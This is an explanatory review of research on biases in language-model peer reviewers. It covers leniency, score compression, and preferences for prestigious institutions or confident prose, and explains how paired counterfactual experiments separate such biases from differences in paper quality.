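# Biases of language-model reviewers toward fluent, prestigious or machine-written research papers

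## What do language-model reviewers do, and when is a preference a bias?

In peer review, researchers judge one another's papers before a journal or conference publishes them. Large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do part of this work. An LLM reviewer reads a manuscript and returns a written review, a score or an accept/reject recommendation. The score may depend only on the science, or it may also depend on the authors' institution, the tone and length of the text, or whether a machine wrote it.

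### How peer review works

When an author submits a manuscript, a few specialists, called reviewers, each write a report on its strengths and weaknesses. At a journal, an editor reads the reports and decides whether to accept it. Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, where thousands of papers arrive at once and more people share the decision. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the process at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which had 24,661 submissions and 17,886 reviewers in 2026. An area chair finds reviewers for a paper, leads their discussion, writes a summary and recommends a decision. Senior area chairs discuss the borderline cases, and the program chairs make the final decision. ICML accepted 26.6% of the submissions.

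Reviewers also give numbers. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) the overall rating in 2026 took one of six values: 0 (strong reject), 2, 4 (just below the acceptance threshold), 6 (just above it), 8 and 10. Three further grades cover separate criteria, whose definitions Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, set out:

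- soundness: whether the evidence supports the claims, and whether the results are correct and rigorous;
- presentation: how clearly and effectively the paper communicates its ideas and results;
- contribution: whether the paper provides new, relevant and valuable knowledge.

In single-blind review, the reviewers know who wrote the paper, but the authors do not know who reviewed it. In double-blind review, neither knows who the other is.

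### How a language model reviews a paper

In the simplest arrangement, the user gives the model a manuscript and a page of instructions, and the model returns a review. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez told three models to act as ICLR reviewers, gave them the conference's reviewing advice and rating scale, and asked for a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions, a rating and a confidence level. They switched off web search so that the models could not look up the papers' outcomes. The 900 reviews cost about 33 cents each.

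In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) had models fill in the ICLR review form one field at a time. The models wrote a summary, then graded soundness, presentation and contribution, then listed strengths and weaknesses, and gave an overall score near the end. Each answer became part of the input for the next, to keep the review consistent. This design could also let a good impression of the prose raise the overall score through the presentation grade, but the study did not test this.

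The largest language-model reviewing system so far ran at AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model examined each paper in five stages: story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could check calculations by running Python code and find earlier work by searching the web. It then drafted a review, criticized the draft and revised it. The system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar each, and gave no scores or recommendations.

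### Where models review papers in 2026

Reviewers mostly use language models privately, by opening a chatbot when they have a report due. The result is usually an LLM-assisted review, which a human signs and scores but a model partly writes. The publisher Frontiers surveyed 1,645 researchers in May and June 2025 and found that 53% of reviewers used AI tools, according to News Ghana's *Artificial Intelligence Reshapes Scientific Peer Review as Adoption Surges*. Only about 19% used them to evaluate methods, statistics or experimental design.

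Some reviewers have a language model write the entire review. Pangram, which sells software for detecting machine-written text, used its own product to class 15,899 reviews at ICLR 2026, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. ICLR separately ran two detectors and sent area chairs the reviews that both flagged as entirely machine-written. Its organizers describe the accuracy of such tools as far from perfect, and they did not treat a flag as proof of a bad review.

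Venues have very different rules on reviewers' use of AI. Fichtl and colleagues checked the policies of 111 venues in May 2026. Of 63 conferences on AI and language processing, 32 allowed reviewers some use of AI, 13 prohibited it and 17 had no policy; AAAI was the only one to run its own AI reviews. Medical journals were stricter. Of 48 journals, 28 prohibited reviewers from using AI, and 15 of the 18 that allowed some use forbade reviewers to upload the manuscript.

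ICML banned LLMs from reviewing in 2025 but tried two policies side by side for 2026. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) presented them as a response to a divided community. Policy A forbids any use of LLMs. Under Policy B, reviewers may use a model to understand the paper and polish their own text, but they may not ask it for strengths and weaknesses or have it write the review. Authors could insist on Policy A, and ICML matched papers with reviewers accordingly.

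In the anonymous survey that Kim and colleagues ran afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used an LLM anyway. Under the permissive policy, 91.5% said they had used one, and 36.5% admitted at least one use that the policy forbids. ICML itself caught far fewer violations. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report 795 offending reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people. ICML rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of them. The organizers concede that their check may catch only the most careless cases, so the 1% is best read as a minimum.

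ICML randomly assigned a subset of papers and reviewers to either a ban on language-model use or a more permissive policy. The average score was 3.31 under the ban and 3.32 under the permissive policy. This is good evidence that limited assistance, as reviewers use it in practice, does not inflate scores overall. It is weaker evidence about bias, because many reviewers ignored the ban, so the two groups differed less in their use of models than intended. The average can also stay the same when some kinds of paper gain and others lose.

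Two other large conferences are also moving away from simple bans:

- ICLR allows limited help. Under ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, anyone who uses a model to write or edit a review must disclose it and hand in the original, self-written assessment.
- The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) told its reviewers in 2025 not to share submissions with any LLM, according to NeurIPS. In 2026 NeurIPS is running an experiment in which consenting reviewers work, paper by paper, with no model, with a model and little guidance, or with a model and structured guidance.

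Official AI reviews without scores, as at AAAI-26, leave the decision to people but may still influence it. In the AAAI survey, 13.8% of responding reviewers and chairs said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper.

Models also review papers that have not been submitted to a conference. Biswas and colleagues mention autonomous "AI scientists", systems that write a paper, then repeatedly critique and revise it. If such a system keeps whichever draft its own reviewer scores highest, a bias in the reviewer directly influences the research, with no area chair to overrule it.

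### What counts as a bias

An LLM reviewer is biased when its score changes because of a feature that the review criteria do not count as merit. A preference alone is not a bias, since reviewers are supposed to prefer some papers to others.

For example, a paper might exist in two versions that have the same experiments, tables and claims, but the second is better written. A model can legitimately raise the presentation grade from 2 to 3 for the second version, because that grade measures clarity. If the model also raises the soundness grade from 2 to 3, it has given a higher grade for the same evidence.

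A higher soundness grade for a more clearly written version of a paper is not always a bias. If the first version was hard to follow, clearer writing can help a reviewer find a control experiment it had missed, and the higher grade then corrects an earlier mistake. This explanation does not apply when both versions report the same evidence equally plainly and differ only in elegance or confidence.

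Bias toward good prose is harder to identify in the overall rating. ICLR's guidance tells reviewers to consider whether a submission is clear as well as correct, rigorous and reproducible, so better prose may justify a somewhat higher rating, but no rule fixes how much higher. A preference for certain institutions is easier to classify as a bias, because none of the three criteria includes affiliation.

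The definition requires causation, which is hard to establish. Papers from famous universities may score higher because they are better, so comparing averages cannot show whether the university's name affected the scores. Researchers therefore change one feature of a manuscript and leave the rest alone.

### Noise, leniency and compression

A small formula helps to keep bias apart from three other things that can go wrong with a score:

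score = a + b × quality + c × feature + chance

Here "quality" is the paper's merit under the venue's criteria, and "feature" is 1 if the paper has, say, a famous affiliation and 0 otherwise. The bias is c. This simplifies real reviewers, for which c may differ between soundness and presentation, or between strong and weak papers.

The last term is random variation. Language models normally choose their words partly by chance, so the same manuscript can receive a 4 in one run and a 6 in the next. This variation favors nobody in particular, and averaging over many runs or papers reduces it but does not reduce a bias.

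A lenient model has a high a, meaning it scores papers higher than human reviewers do, whoever wrote them. If one lenient model grades every paper, the ranking stays the same. Leniency does harm when a fixed score decides acceptance, or when only some papers get the lenient reviewer.

Score compression occurs when b is small: the model uses a narrow band of the scale, so weak and strong papers get similar scores. Compression does not favor any feature, but it amplifies any existing bias, because a small undeserved bonus can then outweigh a real difference in quality.

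### Two comparisons with human reviewers

Two studies from August 2026 show how much leniency and compression vary between models. Both used ICLR 2026 submissions whose human scores and final decisions are public.

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez took 300 papers on matched topics: 100 that ICLR had rejected, 100 accepted as posters and 100 accepted as talks ("orals"), the higher distinction. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each reviewed every paper once. The median ratings were:

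| Decision | Human reviewers | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Poster | 5.33 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Oral | 6.5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Gemini was lenient throughout and gave 16 of the rejected papers a score of 8. GPT-5.4 and Claude gave rejected papers and posters ratings that did not differ significantly from the human ones, but they rated orals lower than human reviewers did. All three models' ratings separated accepted from rejected papers. The human ratings separated orals from posters, but none of the models' ratings did. No model gave a 0 or a 10, though human reviewers gave both.

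The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Each human figure averages several reviewers' ratings, which allows finer distinctions than a single rating in steps of two. The human ratings also influenced the decisions used as the benchmark. The PDFs showed those decisions until the researchers removed the text, so the accepted papers were probably revised versions. Fichtl and colleagues warn that the revisions may already have fixed problems the human reviewers raised.

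Fichtl and colleagues avoided that last problem by collecting 50 submissions before revised versions appeared. Their models are older and did worse. Human reviewers gave an average score of 4.3, while GPT-5 gave 6.8 and Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL both gave 7.9. Phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution" appeared in 47 of 50 Llama reviews, 21 of 50 from Qwen and 16 of 50 from GPT-5, compared with 44 of 192 human reviews. The model reviews were several times longer, which gives stock phrases more chances to appear. But length does not explain Llama's total, since GPT-5 wrote the longest reviews and used the phrases least among the models.

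Part of the gap in scores comes from the different scales. The prompt used a ten-point NeurIPS-style scale, on which 5 already means "borderline accept", while the human reviewers used ICLR's six values, so the averages are not directly comparable. But GPT-5 was lenient even on the scale it was given, scoring the rejected papers 6.4 on average, which is above the acceptance line.

Compression was extreme in two of the models. Llama gave rejected papers an average of 8.03 and accepted ones 8.00; for Qwen the gap was 0.09 points in favor of the accepted papers. GPT-5 separated the two groups by 0.87 points and the human reviewers by 1.53. Suppose now that a famous affiliation were worth 0.3 points. On the human scores that would be a fifth of the distance between an average rejected and an average accepted paper. On GPT-5's it would be about a third, and on Llama's it would swamp the difference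 altogether. (The scales differ, so the proportions are rough.)

Only some LLM reviewers are lenient, and only under some prompts. Neither study shows whether the newer models or the different instructions explain the first study's better result, and neither altered a manuscript to see which of its features changed the score.

### The human baseline

Human reviewers are also an imperfect standard. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, say the known faults of human review include low agreement between reviewers, failure to detect major errors, and bias due to authors' characteristics. Kim and colleagues describe an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw inserted in a paper. In Fichtl and colleagues' ICLR sample, a human review covered on average 27% of the weaknesses that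 the paper's other human reviewers raised.

Double-blind review is partly meant to keep names from influencing reviewers, but it does not keep language from influencing them. A person who has struggled through clumsy English still has that experience in mind when grading soundness, and a model might do much the same. Models may also have learned this habit from people. King and Worthington list a preference for authors from a certain institution, or with a certain seniority or fame, among the biases that models could learn from human training data.

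In their own experiment, they compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 reviews by well-paid experts, and both a second model and former journal editors preferred Claude's. But the experts had instructions to help the author rather than to judge whether the paper suited a journal, so the result concerns the quality of advice. A model that gives better advice than an expert could still score a paper half a point higher because it came from a famous university.

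The errors of human and language-model reviewers also combine differently. ICML's 17,886 reviewers have different tastes, so some of their prejudices cancel out across the reviews of a paper. At AAAI-26, one system reviewed all 22,977 papers, so any preference it had for a style of writing would have applied to all of them.

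## How can a bias be told apart from a difference in quality?

Comparing the average scores of papers with and without some feature cannot reveal a bias, because strong research groups tend to both write well and do good work.

The score formula from the previous section shows what such a comparison measures:

difference in average scores = c + b × (difference in average quality)

Here c is the bias. The second term can be large even when c is zero, and a bigger sample does not remove it. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) describe the same problem in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. If the negative answers in a dataset also contain more typos, comparing them with the positive answers measures the effect of typos as well as tone, and can show a large effect of tone in a model that ignores it.

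Researchers can try to adjust for quality using the scores human reviewers gave the same papers. This helps only partly, because human scores are noisy and people may also respond to good prose. Altering the papers is more reliable.

### The experiment step by step

A counterfactual pair is two versions of one manuscript that differ in a single feature and report the same science. Quality is equal in both, so it drops out when one score is subtracted from the other. The experiment has six steps:

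1. Choose the papers. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, drew 504 submissions to ICLR 2026: 12 accepted and 12 rejected papers from each of 21 subject areas. Including rejected papers matters because a bias might affect only weak papers or only strong ones.
2. Change one feature. For affiliation this is easy: in *Justice in Judgment* (2025), an audit of identity bias, the researchers keep the paper fixed and vary one detail about its authors at a time. For style, someone has to rewrite the text. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 write four versions of each paper (native-sounding, non-native-sounding, high-confidence and low-confidence) and told it to preserve all claims, numbers, citations and technical terms.
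3. Check that the change took. The low-confidence versions contained 13.6 hedges (words such as "may" or "suggests") per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the high-confidence versions.
4. Check that the content survived, with automatic measures, human readers or both.
5. Have each version reviewed separately. The model receives one version at a time and has no sign that another exists. Showing both together would draw attention to the only thing that differs, which does not happen in real reviewing.
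6. Compare the scores within each paper, and only then average across papers.

### What the researchers calculate

For each paper, the paired difference is

d = s(changed) − s(original)

where s is the overall score. The average of d estimates the bias c. Three other figures describe the pattern behind the average.

The preference ratio is the number of papers whose changed version scored higher, divided by the number whose original scored higher. The sign test calculates how likely a split at least this uneven would be if the change had no effect. It leaves out ties and assumes that either version in each remaining pair is equally likely to score higher. The decision-flip rate is the share of papers for which one version scores above the acceptance threshold and the other below it.

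Suppose a researcher takes 20 papers that carry the name of a little-known university, replaces that name with a famous university's, and has a model review each version once. The model accepts any paper it scores 6 or more.

| Paired difference d | Papers | Papers whose decision flips |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | 9 | 3 |
| 0 | 8 | 0 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 |

The differences add up to 9 points, so the average is 9/20 = 0.45. The famous name scores higher on ten papers and lower on two, a preference ratio of 5. The probability that 12 tosses of a fair coin split 10 to 2 or more unevenly, in either direction, is 0.04, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Five of the 20 decisions (25%) flip, four of them in favor of the famous name.

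If the researcher had used only ten papers and found five wins, one loss and four ties, the ratio would still be 5. But the probability of a split this uneven arising by chance would be 0.22, so the experiment would have shown very little.

A high ratio can also go with a small effect, because the ratio ignores ties and the size of each difference. For instance, GPT-5.5 preferred Macharla Vasu and colleagues' high-confidence versions 2.7 times as often as the low-confidence ones. But it gave both versions the same score on 72% of the papers, and the average scores differed by only 0.14 points on a ten-point scale.

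When a reviewer accepts one version of a paper and rejects the other, only an imbalance between the two directions is evidence of bias. Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted only the native-sounding version of 11.1% of the papers and only the non-native-sounding version of 10.9%, so about 22% of its decisions flipped although it had no measurable preference. Lenient reviewers may rarely flip even if they prefer one version. Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL gave average scores of about 7 to 8, so their decisions almost never flipped at a threshold of 4.5.

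### Measuring the reviewer's noise

Researchers also need to know how much scores vary when the paper stays the same. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had six models each review the same ten papers ten times. The first column of figures below gives the standard deviation of a paper's scores, which is the typical distance of a single score from that paper's average. The other two columns are calculated from it.

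| Reviewer | Within-paper standard deviation | Same, for the difference between two single reviews | Standard error of the average difference over 504 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.85 | 1.20 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.24 | 1.75 | 0.08 |

When Gemini 3.5 Flash scores two versions of a single paper, a one-point gap between them can't be distinguished from noise. An average gap of 0.2 points over 504 papers is hard to attribute to noise. An author who tries two wordings on a chatbot, once each, therefore can't tell from a one-point gap whether it favors either wording.

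The size of the differences can mislead for the same reason. Ignoring direction, Gemini's scores for the two versions differed by an average of 1.20 points when the versions differed in language proficiency and 1.23 points when they differed in confidence. Only the score differences for confidence leaned significantly in one direction.

### Rewriting in both directions

A rewritten paper differs from its original in more than the intended feature, because the rewriting model also smooths sentences, corrects typos and adds phrases it tends to use. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the original papers an average score of 5.29, the high-confidence versions 4.74 and the low-confidence versions 4.52. Comparing the two rewrites, confidence raises the score by 0.22 points, whereas comparing only the originals with the high-confidence versions would make confidence appear to lower it by about half a point.

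Claude Opus 5's rewriting seems to have lowered both scores, though tone may not be the only reason. The instructions also required it to delete every mention of an appendix, so the rewrites lacked the originals' references to supporting material.

Reber and colleagues developed a more formal version of this safeguard. Their method rewrites a text to change the feature, then rewrites the result to change it back, and compares the two rewrites. A positive film review, for example, becomes negative and then positive again. GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos while rewriting, but the corrections cancel out because both compared texts are rewrites.

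They prove that the method gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The first is that the side effects of rewriting do not depend on its direction. This would fail if the model fixed more typos when it makes a text positive than when it makes one negative. The second is that the side effects add the same amount to the score whether or not the feature is present, which would not hold for a reviewer that penalizes typos only in confident papers.

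### Positive controls, other rewriters and newer papers

When an experiment finds no effect, the reviewer may be unbiased, or the experiment may be too weak to detect a bias. Researchers can use a positive control to help tell these apart, deliberately making the reviewer biased and checking that the experiment detects it. After finding little difference between native-sounding and non-native-sounding versions, Macharla Vasu and colleagues told the models to place substantial weight on linguistic style and repeated the test on 126 papers.

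The preference ratio in favor of native-sounding prose was now 6.8 for GPT-5.5, 4.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2.9 for Gemma 3 and 2.2 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The versions therefore did differ in ways that these four models could detect. The control failed for Qwen3-VL and GLM-4.7, whose ratios of 1.7 and 1.0 were not significant, so the original finding of no effect is weaker evidence for those two. (The biased prompt also left out the review criteria, but shortened neutral prompts produced no preference in Claude Sonnet 4.6, the one model tested with them.)

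If only Claude Opus 5 rewrites the papers, the experiment tests just one model's version of confident writing. Using several rewriting models helps show whether the result depends on that choice. Macharla Vasu and colleagues used the same rewriter throughout so that all six reviewers would judge the same texts. That makes the reviewers comparable, but the result might differ with another rewriter.

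The papers should also be newer than the reviewer's training data. A model trained on data that includes a paper's acceptance decision may score both versions to match it, which would usually shrink the measured difference. The training data may also identify who really wrote the paper, which could invalidate a test of affiliation. Macharla Vasu and colleagues chose models whose training data ended before 2026 so that it could not include the ICLR 2026 decisions. The data could still have included an earlier version of a paper that its authors had posted online.

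### Where a careful experiment can still go wrong

The hardest requirement to meet is that the rewrite not change the paper's scientific content. A common check compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent passages, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The low-confidence versions scored 0.998 out of 1 for similarity to the originals. However, this score barely changes when a claim is weakened, because a passage about a new training method is still about that method after "improves" becomes "may improve".

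AlignScore, which measures whether one text's statements are consistent with another's, gave the low-confidence versions 0.895 and the other three kinds of rewrite between 0.963 and 0.982. Removing hedges and boosters before the comparison raised the low-confidence score to 0.935. Macharla Vasu and colleagues conclude that the measure is sensitive to these words. They are probably right, but a hedge can also change what a paper claims.

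Their own sample rewrites contain changes of this kind. In one passage, the requirement that a rewrite "should preserve the scientific content" of the paper becomes, in the high-confidence version, a factual claim that it "preserves" that content. In another, papers that "also differ" in quality become papers that "invariably differ". A careful reviewer could have good reasons to score such versions differently, and the measured preference would then partly reflect a change in content. Editing single words by rule limits unintended changes elsewhere, but inserting "may" into a claim still weakens it.

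Comparing two rewrites removes the rewriter's influence only if that influence is equally strong in both. In the high-confidence versions, 80% of the matched sentences were identical to the original, compared with 72% in the low-confidence versions. Ignoring hedges and boosters barely narrowed the gap. So the low-confidence papers contain more of Claude Opus 5's own wording as well as more hedging, and a reviewer could react to either.

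Another weakness is easy to hide behind a large number of runs. Suppose an experiment uses n papers and reviews each version m times. If the true effect varies between papers with standard deviation t, and repeated scores vary with standard deviation σ, then

standard error of the average difference = √(t²/n + 2σ²/(nm))

More runs per paper shrink only the second term. Suppose t = σ = 0.5 and the experiment uses about 1,000 reviews. Spreading them over 500 papers gives a standard error of 0.04. Using only three papers, with 167 reviews per version, gives 0.29, and a million reviews of the same three papers would barely lower it. Such an experiment can measure precisely how a model treats those three papers, but it provides very little evidence about papers in general.

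### Damaging papers on purpose

Instead of changing only style, researchers can damage a paper in a known way and see which scores fall. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review*, did this with 508 papers accepted at ICLR 2024. GPT-4o made three altered versions of each:

- contribution: it exaggerated the novelty and removed citations of closely related work;
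- soundness: it removed or obscured important details of the method;
- presentation: it added typos and clumsy or disorganized sentences.

The researchers checked 100 edits of each kind by hand and found that at least 99 worked as intended. GPT-4o then reviewed the papers. Its average overall rating fell by 0.04 points out of ten for exaggerated novelty, 0.07 for missing methods and 0.04 for bad presentation. None of these declines was significant.

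The model's weak reaction to typos is reassuring, since typos should not affect a judgment of the science, but its weak reaction to missing methods is a failure, because the paper had become worse. A model that barely reacts to anything will look unbiased in a bias test. An experiment on style is therefore more informative if it also includes a real flaw and measures how far the score falls.

The result Li and colleagues emphasize most is that removing methodological details significantly lowered the presentation grade but not the soundness grade. They concluded that the model mistakes missing methods for poor writing. The evidence for this is weak, because the average fall in the presentation grade rounds to 0.00 on a four-point scale and Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no significant change in the same test.

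They also tested whether the scores before and after were equivalent, meaning that any difference was too small to matter. They allowed differences of up to half a point on the four-point grades and a full point on the overall rating. These limits are generous, since GPT-5's average scores for accepted and rejected papers in Fichtl and colleagues' sample were only 0.87 points apart. The limits mattered little here because the observed changes were so small, but they could allow scores that differ because of a substantial bias to be counted as equivalent.

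GPT-4o behaved differently as a meta-reviewer, the role of an area chair, in which it read the paper together with the human reviews and the authors' reply. All three kinds of damage now raised the overall score. The increase depended on the output format:

| Output format | Exaggerated novelty | Missing methods | Bad presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate grades first | +0.08 | +0.09 | +0.06 |
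| Score and decision only | +0.34 | +0.36 | +0.32 |
| ICLR's meta-review form | +0.47 | +0.48 | +0.47 |

Three unrelated kinds of damage had almost the same effect, which suggests a common cause. Li and colleagues suggest self-preference, since GPT-4o had rewritten parts of every damaged paper. But if that were the cause, GPT-4o should also have raised its scores for the same papers when it was an ordinary reviewer, and it did not. Alternatively, the scores for the undamaged papers may have been unusual, which would affect all three comparisons because they share that baseline. Having GPT-4o rewrite the papers without damaging them would have helped to separate these explanations.

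### Changing the prompt, the tone and the context

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, used one design for several features. They took 100 papers from ICLR 2025, 25 each from the orals, spotlights, posters and rejections, removed the authors' details, and had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 score them from 0 to 10. They then made three kinds of change:

- one sentence in the model's instructions said that the paper came from a world-leading lab or from a lesser-known institution;
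- the main claims became cautious, neutral or bold;
- the model also received summaries of related work that presented the research field as flourishing or stagnant.

The table gives the average change from the unaltered version, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Change | Gemini 2.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| World-leading lab | +0.21 (0.12 to 0.29) | +0.29 (0.21 to 0.38) |
| Lesser-known institution | −0.85 (−0.97 to −0.74) | −0.59 (−0.70 to −0.47) |
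| Cautious claims | −0.52 (−0.62 to −0.41) | −0.26 (−0.35 to −0.17) |
| Neutral claims | −0.03 (−0.11 to 0.05) | −0.07 (−0.15 to 0.01) |
| Bold claims | −0.10 (−0.18 to −0.02) | −0.24 (−0.38 to −0.10) |
| Flourishing field | +0.16 (0.02 to 0.29) | +0.03 (−0.11 to 0.16) |
| Stagnant field | −0.06 (−0.21 to 0.10) | −0.31 (−0.46 to −0.17) |

Wang and colleagues tested these changes with paired permutation tests, which repeatedly reverse the signs of randomly chosen paired differences and count how often the average is as extreme as the real one. If no change had any effect, fourteen comparisons at the usual 5% level would produce 0.7 false alarms on average. The two weakest significant results, both from Gemini 2.5 (bold claims and the flourishing field), are therefore only suggestive.

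The prestige result comes from showing the model the same manuscript in every condition, so rewriting cannot have lowered the paper's quality. However, the affiliation appears in the instructions, and a user who mentions there that a paper comes from a lesser-known institution implies that this is relevant. The model may be following that hint. A university's name on the title page doesn't imply this, so these figures probably overstate the effect of prestige in ordinary single-blind review.

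GPT-5.1 scored the bold versions 0.24 points below the baseline, almost as large a drop as for the cautious ones, although Wang and colleagues summarize the scores for bold versions as nearly identical to the baseline. The neutral versions lost very little, so the drops apparently came from the bold and cautious tones rather than from rewriting in itself.

Comparing only the cautious and bold versions would have shown a difference of 0.02 points for GPT-5.1 and missed its reaction. A good design therefore needs four texts: the original, a neutral rewrite and one rewrite in each direction.

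The effect of the field summaries is less clearly a bias, because reviewers may reasonably consider the state of a field when they judge a paper's significance. The slanted summaries are partly at fault, and a model could check them if it could search the literature.

### Learning from real reviews

Experiments with altered papers show what causes a bias, but their reviews don't affect real decisions and no people take part. Conference records cover real decisions and people who use models in their own way. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analyzed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML to test whether LLM-assisted reviews are especially favorable to LLM-assisted papers. They counted a text as LLM-assisted if its word frequencies suggested that a model had written more than 15% of it.

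Their regression, a formula fitted to the data, has this form:

rating = β0 + β1 × (LLM-assisted paper) + β2 × (LLM-assisted review) + β3 × (both) + subject area + error

Each bracket is 1 if its description applies and 0 otherwise. β0 is the expected rating when neither the paper nor the review is LLM-assisted, and β1 is how much that rating changes when only the paper is. An LLM-assisted review adds β2 to the rating of a paper that is not LLM-assisted and β2 + β3 to the rating of one that is. The interaction, β3, therefore measures how much more lenient LLM-assisted reviews are toward LLM-assisted papers than toward other papers.

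A positive β3 is evidence of favoritism only under strong assumptions. Among papers in the same subject area and with the same LLM status, whether a reviewer uses a model must be unrelated to the rating the paper would otherwise receive. This fails if, for example, reviewers use a model more often when a paper is badly written.

Reviews must also not influence each other. Sharma and colleagues had only the final ratings, recorded after reviewers had read each other's reports. They argue that this is a minor problem because 75 to 81% of reviews do not change, and because discussion tends to bring ratings together, which would hide an interaction rather than create one.

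The researchers also compared ratings within each of the 10,945 papers that had at least one LLM-assisted and one ordinary review, subtracting the average ordinary rating from the average LLM-assisted rating. Both averages are for the same paper, so differences in paper quality cannot explain a gap between them. But the reviewers are different people, and those who use a model may be more generous even without it.

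Differences in quality can also distort comparisons of these differences between groups of papers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an LLM-assisted review adds 0.6 points to any weak paper's score and 0.2 to any strong one's, whether or not an LLM helped write the paper. If 80% of LLM-assisted papers are weak, their scores rise by an average of 0.52 points. If 40% of the other papers are weak, their scores rise by an average of 0.36. The regression then gives a β3 of 0.16, although no reviewer has favored machine-written text. Sharma and colleagues concluded that a similar effect explained the positive interaction they first found in the conference data.

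## Do they favor famous institutions and authors?

Most of the models tested score the same paper slightly higher when it carries the name of a famous university. In one experiment, the name of a famous economist raised scores much more. The effects of the author's gender are small and differ in direction between models. One audit from August 2026 found no effect of affiliation.

### Ten papers and four universities

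In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted a method from hiring research, in which employers receive similar résumés under different names. They took ten recent articles from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) and attributed each to an invented author at one of four universities. Harvard and Stanford represented high prestige. Bridgewater State University, about 30 miles from Harvard, and California State University, Stanislaus, about 90 miles from Stanford, represented low prestige.

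The 40 invented names suggested men and women of several ethnic groups. GPT-4o-mini judged every combination of paper, name and university 50 times, and another 500 runs showed no author. Five separate prompts asked for an editor's score from 1 to 100, a decision on whether to reject the paper without review (a "desk rejection"), a reviewer's score, written comments, and a recommendation on whether to reject. Howell and colleagues collected the 402,500 responses between December 2024 and February 2025. The averages were:

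| | No author shown | Bridgewater or Stanislaus | Harvard or Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor's score | 81.4 | 81.7 | 82.5 |
| Reviewer's score | 71.8 | 72.0 | 72.4 |
| Desk rejections | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Reviewer recommends rejection | 8.2% | 6.9% | 6.4% |

A famous university raised the editor's score by 0.8 points and the reviewer's by 0.4, less than a tenth of a standard deviation in each case. Desk rejections did not change, because no paper was close enough to the threshold for a name to affect the decision. GPT-4o-mini desk-rejected only biology papers. There were three of these, and it apparently rejected one of them almost every time.

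Howell and colleagues most emphasize their finding that showing an author's identity lowered rejection recommendations by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the 6.7% average. The evidence for this is weak. The blind runs produced 41 rejections out of 500, and the rate for named authors would have produced about 34. A simple comparison of the two rates gives a p-value of 0.22. The researchers' regression gives much less uncertainty, but it estimates that uncertainty from the variation between author names, and the blind runs have no names.

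The anonymous papers also did worse than those from Bridgewater and Stanislaus. If the effect is real, part of it comes from having any named author, rather than a prestigious one.

### Which results survive correction

Howell and colleagues ran 65 tests on the separate scientific fields alone. If no effect existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 96%. They therefore used the Holm correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. They applied it separately to each group of tests, and these results survived:

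- Low prestige reduced the editor's score in every field: by 0.5% in the physical sciences, 1.1% in biology and 1.7% in the social sciences, or roughly 0.4 to 1.4 points.
- Low prestige reduced the reviewer's score by 0.5% in the physical sciences. The reductions in the other two fields did not survive.
- Women did worse relative to men at the low-prestige universities than at the high-prestige ones. The difference was 0.6% in the reviewer's score and 1.6 percentage points in rejection recommendations.
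- A few penalties for women or Black authors survived, none larger than 0.5% of the score.

The result for women combines two opposite effects. The rate of rejection recommendations was 1.0 percentage point lower for women than for men at Harvard and Stanford, and 0.6 points higher at the other two universities. Neither figure is significant after correction, but the difference between them is.

Prestige changed rejection recommendations by only 0.5 percentage points overall (p = 0.045), and Howell and colleagues do not consider the effect robust. It was 1.6 points for the three biology papers and zero in the other fields. They suggest that because biology depends on well-equipped laboratories, an affiliation reveals more about whether the work is credible. But the largest penalty in the editor's scores was in the social sciences, which does not fit this explanation.

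Despite the very large number of responses, the study is limited by its use of only ten papers and one model, which was already old when the revised study appeared. All ten papers had passed peer review at a leading journal. Howell and colleagues expect prestige to matter more for borderline submissions, but they did not test any.

### Nine models and 252 papers

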